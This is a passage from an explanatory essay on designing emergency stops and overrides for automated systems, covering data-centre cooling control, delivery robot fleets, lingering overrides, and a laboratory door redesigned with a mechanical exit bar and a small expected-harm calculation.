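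The approach has since spread beyond Google's own buildings. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and Google reported live trials with the building-technology company Trane that cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities. Data Centre Magazine (2026) called Google's use of machine learning the industry's most visible deployment and cited a 40% saving. That figure comes from the earlier system, which only made recommendations, so it is little evidence of how the autonomous system has performed.

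### Where the rules conflict

If anyone can use a control in a second, anyone can also use it by mistake or out of malice. A hinged cover prevents most accidental presses, and people understand it without instructions, unlike a three-second hold. But lifting the cover takes time, so it suits a machine whose dangers develop slowly better than it suits an industrial press.

Malicious stopping is a bigger problem when the stop works over a network. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* warns that connecting factory safety systems to other networks creates new cybersecurity risks. Someone who steals one password could stop 500 delivery robots at once, perhaps in the middle of the road. A company could let any bystander stop a single robot with a button on its body, but require two members of staff to stop the whole fleet remotely. Requiring two people would make a genuine fleet-wide stop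 slower.

Good exit states help with both problems. If every robot pulls over and waits when stopped, a prank disrupts some deliveries and an accidental press causes a delay of a few minutes. Designers have less reason to make stopping difficult when needless stops do little harm.

Lasting overrides create the opposite danger. An operator switches off a protection because of a faulty sensor, a mechanic replaces the sensor, and nobody switches the protection back on. The next operator assumes it is working. Switching the protection back on automatically after an hour would prevent this, but it would also bring back the behaviour that endangered the MAX crews.

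It is better for the machine to prompt people to review an override. A visible sign can show that the protection is off, each new shift can confirm that it knows, and the machine can be set not to start the next task until someone decides whether to keep the override. The override then lasts through the current task, however long that takes. People may learn to click through the prompt, especially if the same sensor fails every week, so the company also has to repair the sensor.

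### The laboratory door, redesigned

The old controller could protect the corridor only by using a magnet that locked the door in both directions. The people outside need the door closed and may need it locked to keep others from entering, but neither requires locking the technician inside. In the new design, a spring closes the door and the controller can lock only the outside handle.

| Rule | Change to the door |
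|---|---|
| Separate stop path | A push bar on the inside opens the door mechanically, without software, sensors or power |
| One familiar action | The technician pushes the bar, as on any fire exit |
| Wins over everything | The controller's lock has no connection to the bar |
| Lasts | A key in the corridor unlocks the outside handle until someone turns it back |
| Own controls intact | Using the bar or the key leaves the lights, ventilation and intercom on |
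| Limited authority | Two different gas sensors must agree before the outside handle locks; if they disagree, the door closes unlocked and an alarm sounds |
| Reports | Displays on both sides show both readings and whether the handle is locked |
| Exit for each stage | If someone is in the doorway, the door waits; if the power fails, it closes and the handle unlocks |
| Rehearsed | Staff set off the alarm at random moments each month and time the way out |

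In the earlier example, needless sealing did 1 unit of harm, gas in the corridor did 60, and trapping the technician with real gas did 20. Suppose that when there is gas, leaving through a door that closes behind her lets out enough to do 3 units of harm. At a 2% probability of gas, the average harm was about 1.4 units with the old door sealed and 1.2 with it open. With the new door it is 0.06. Average harm is lower with the new door at every probability of gas, so the technician can be allowed to leave even if the controller is wrong about the gas.

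Those 3 units are a guess. If the gas is so toxic that opening the door once could kill someone, the laboratory needs a second door with a small lobby between the two.

Other risks remain. The technician may faint before she reaches the bar. A solvent could set off both sensors, or both could miss a leak. A colleague who sees her on the floor may turn the key, go in without breathing equipment and collapse beside her. Sooner or later someone will prop the door open, and the monthly drill will catch this only if the door is propped open that day.
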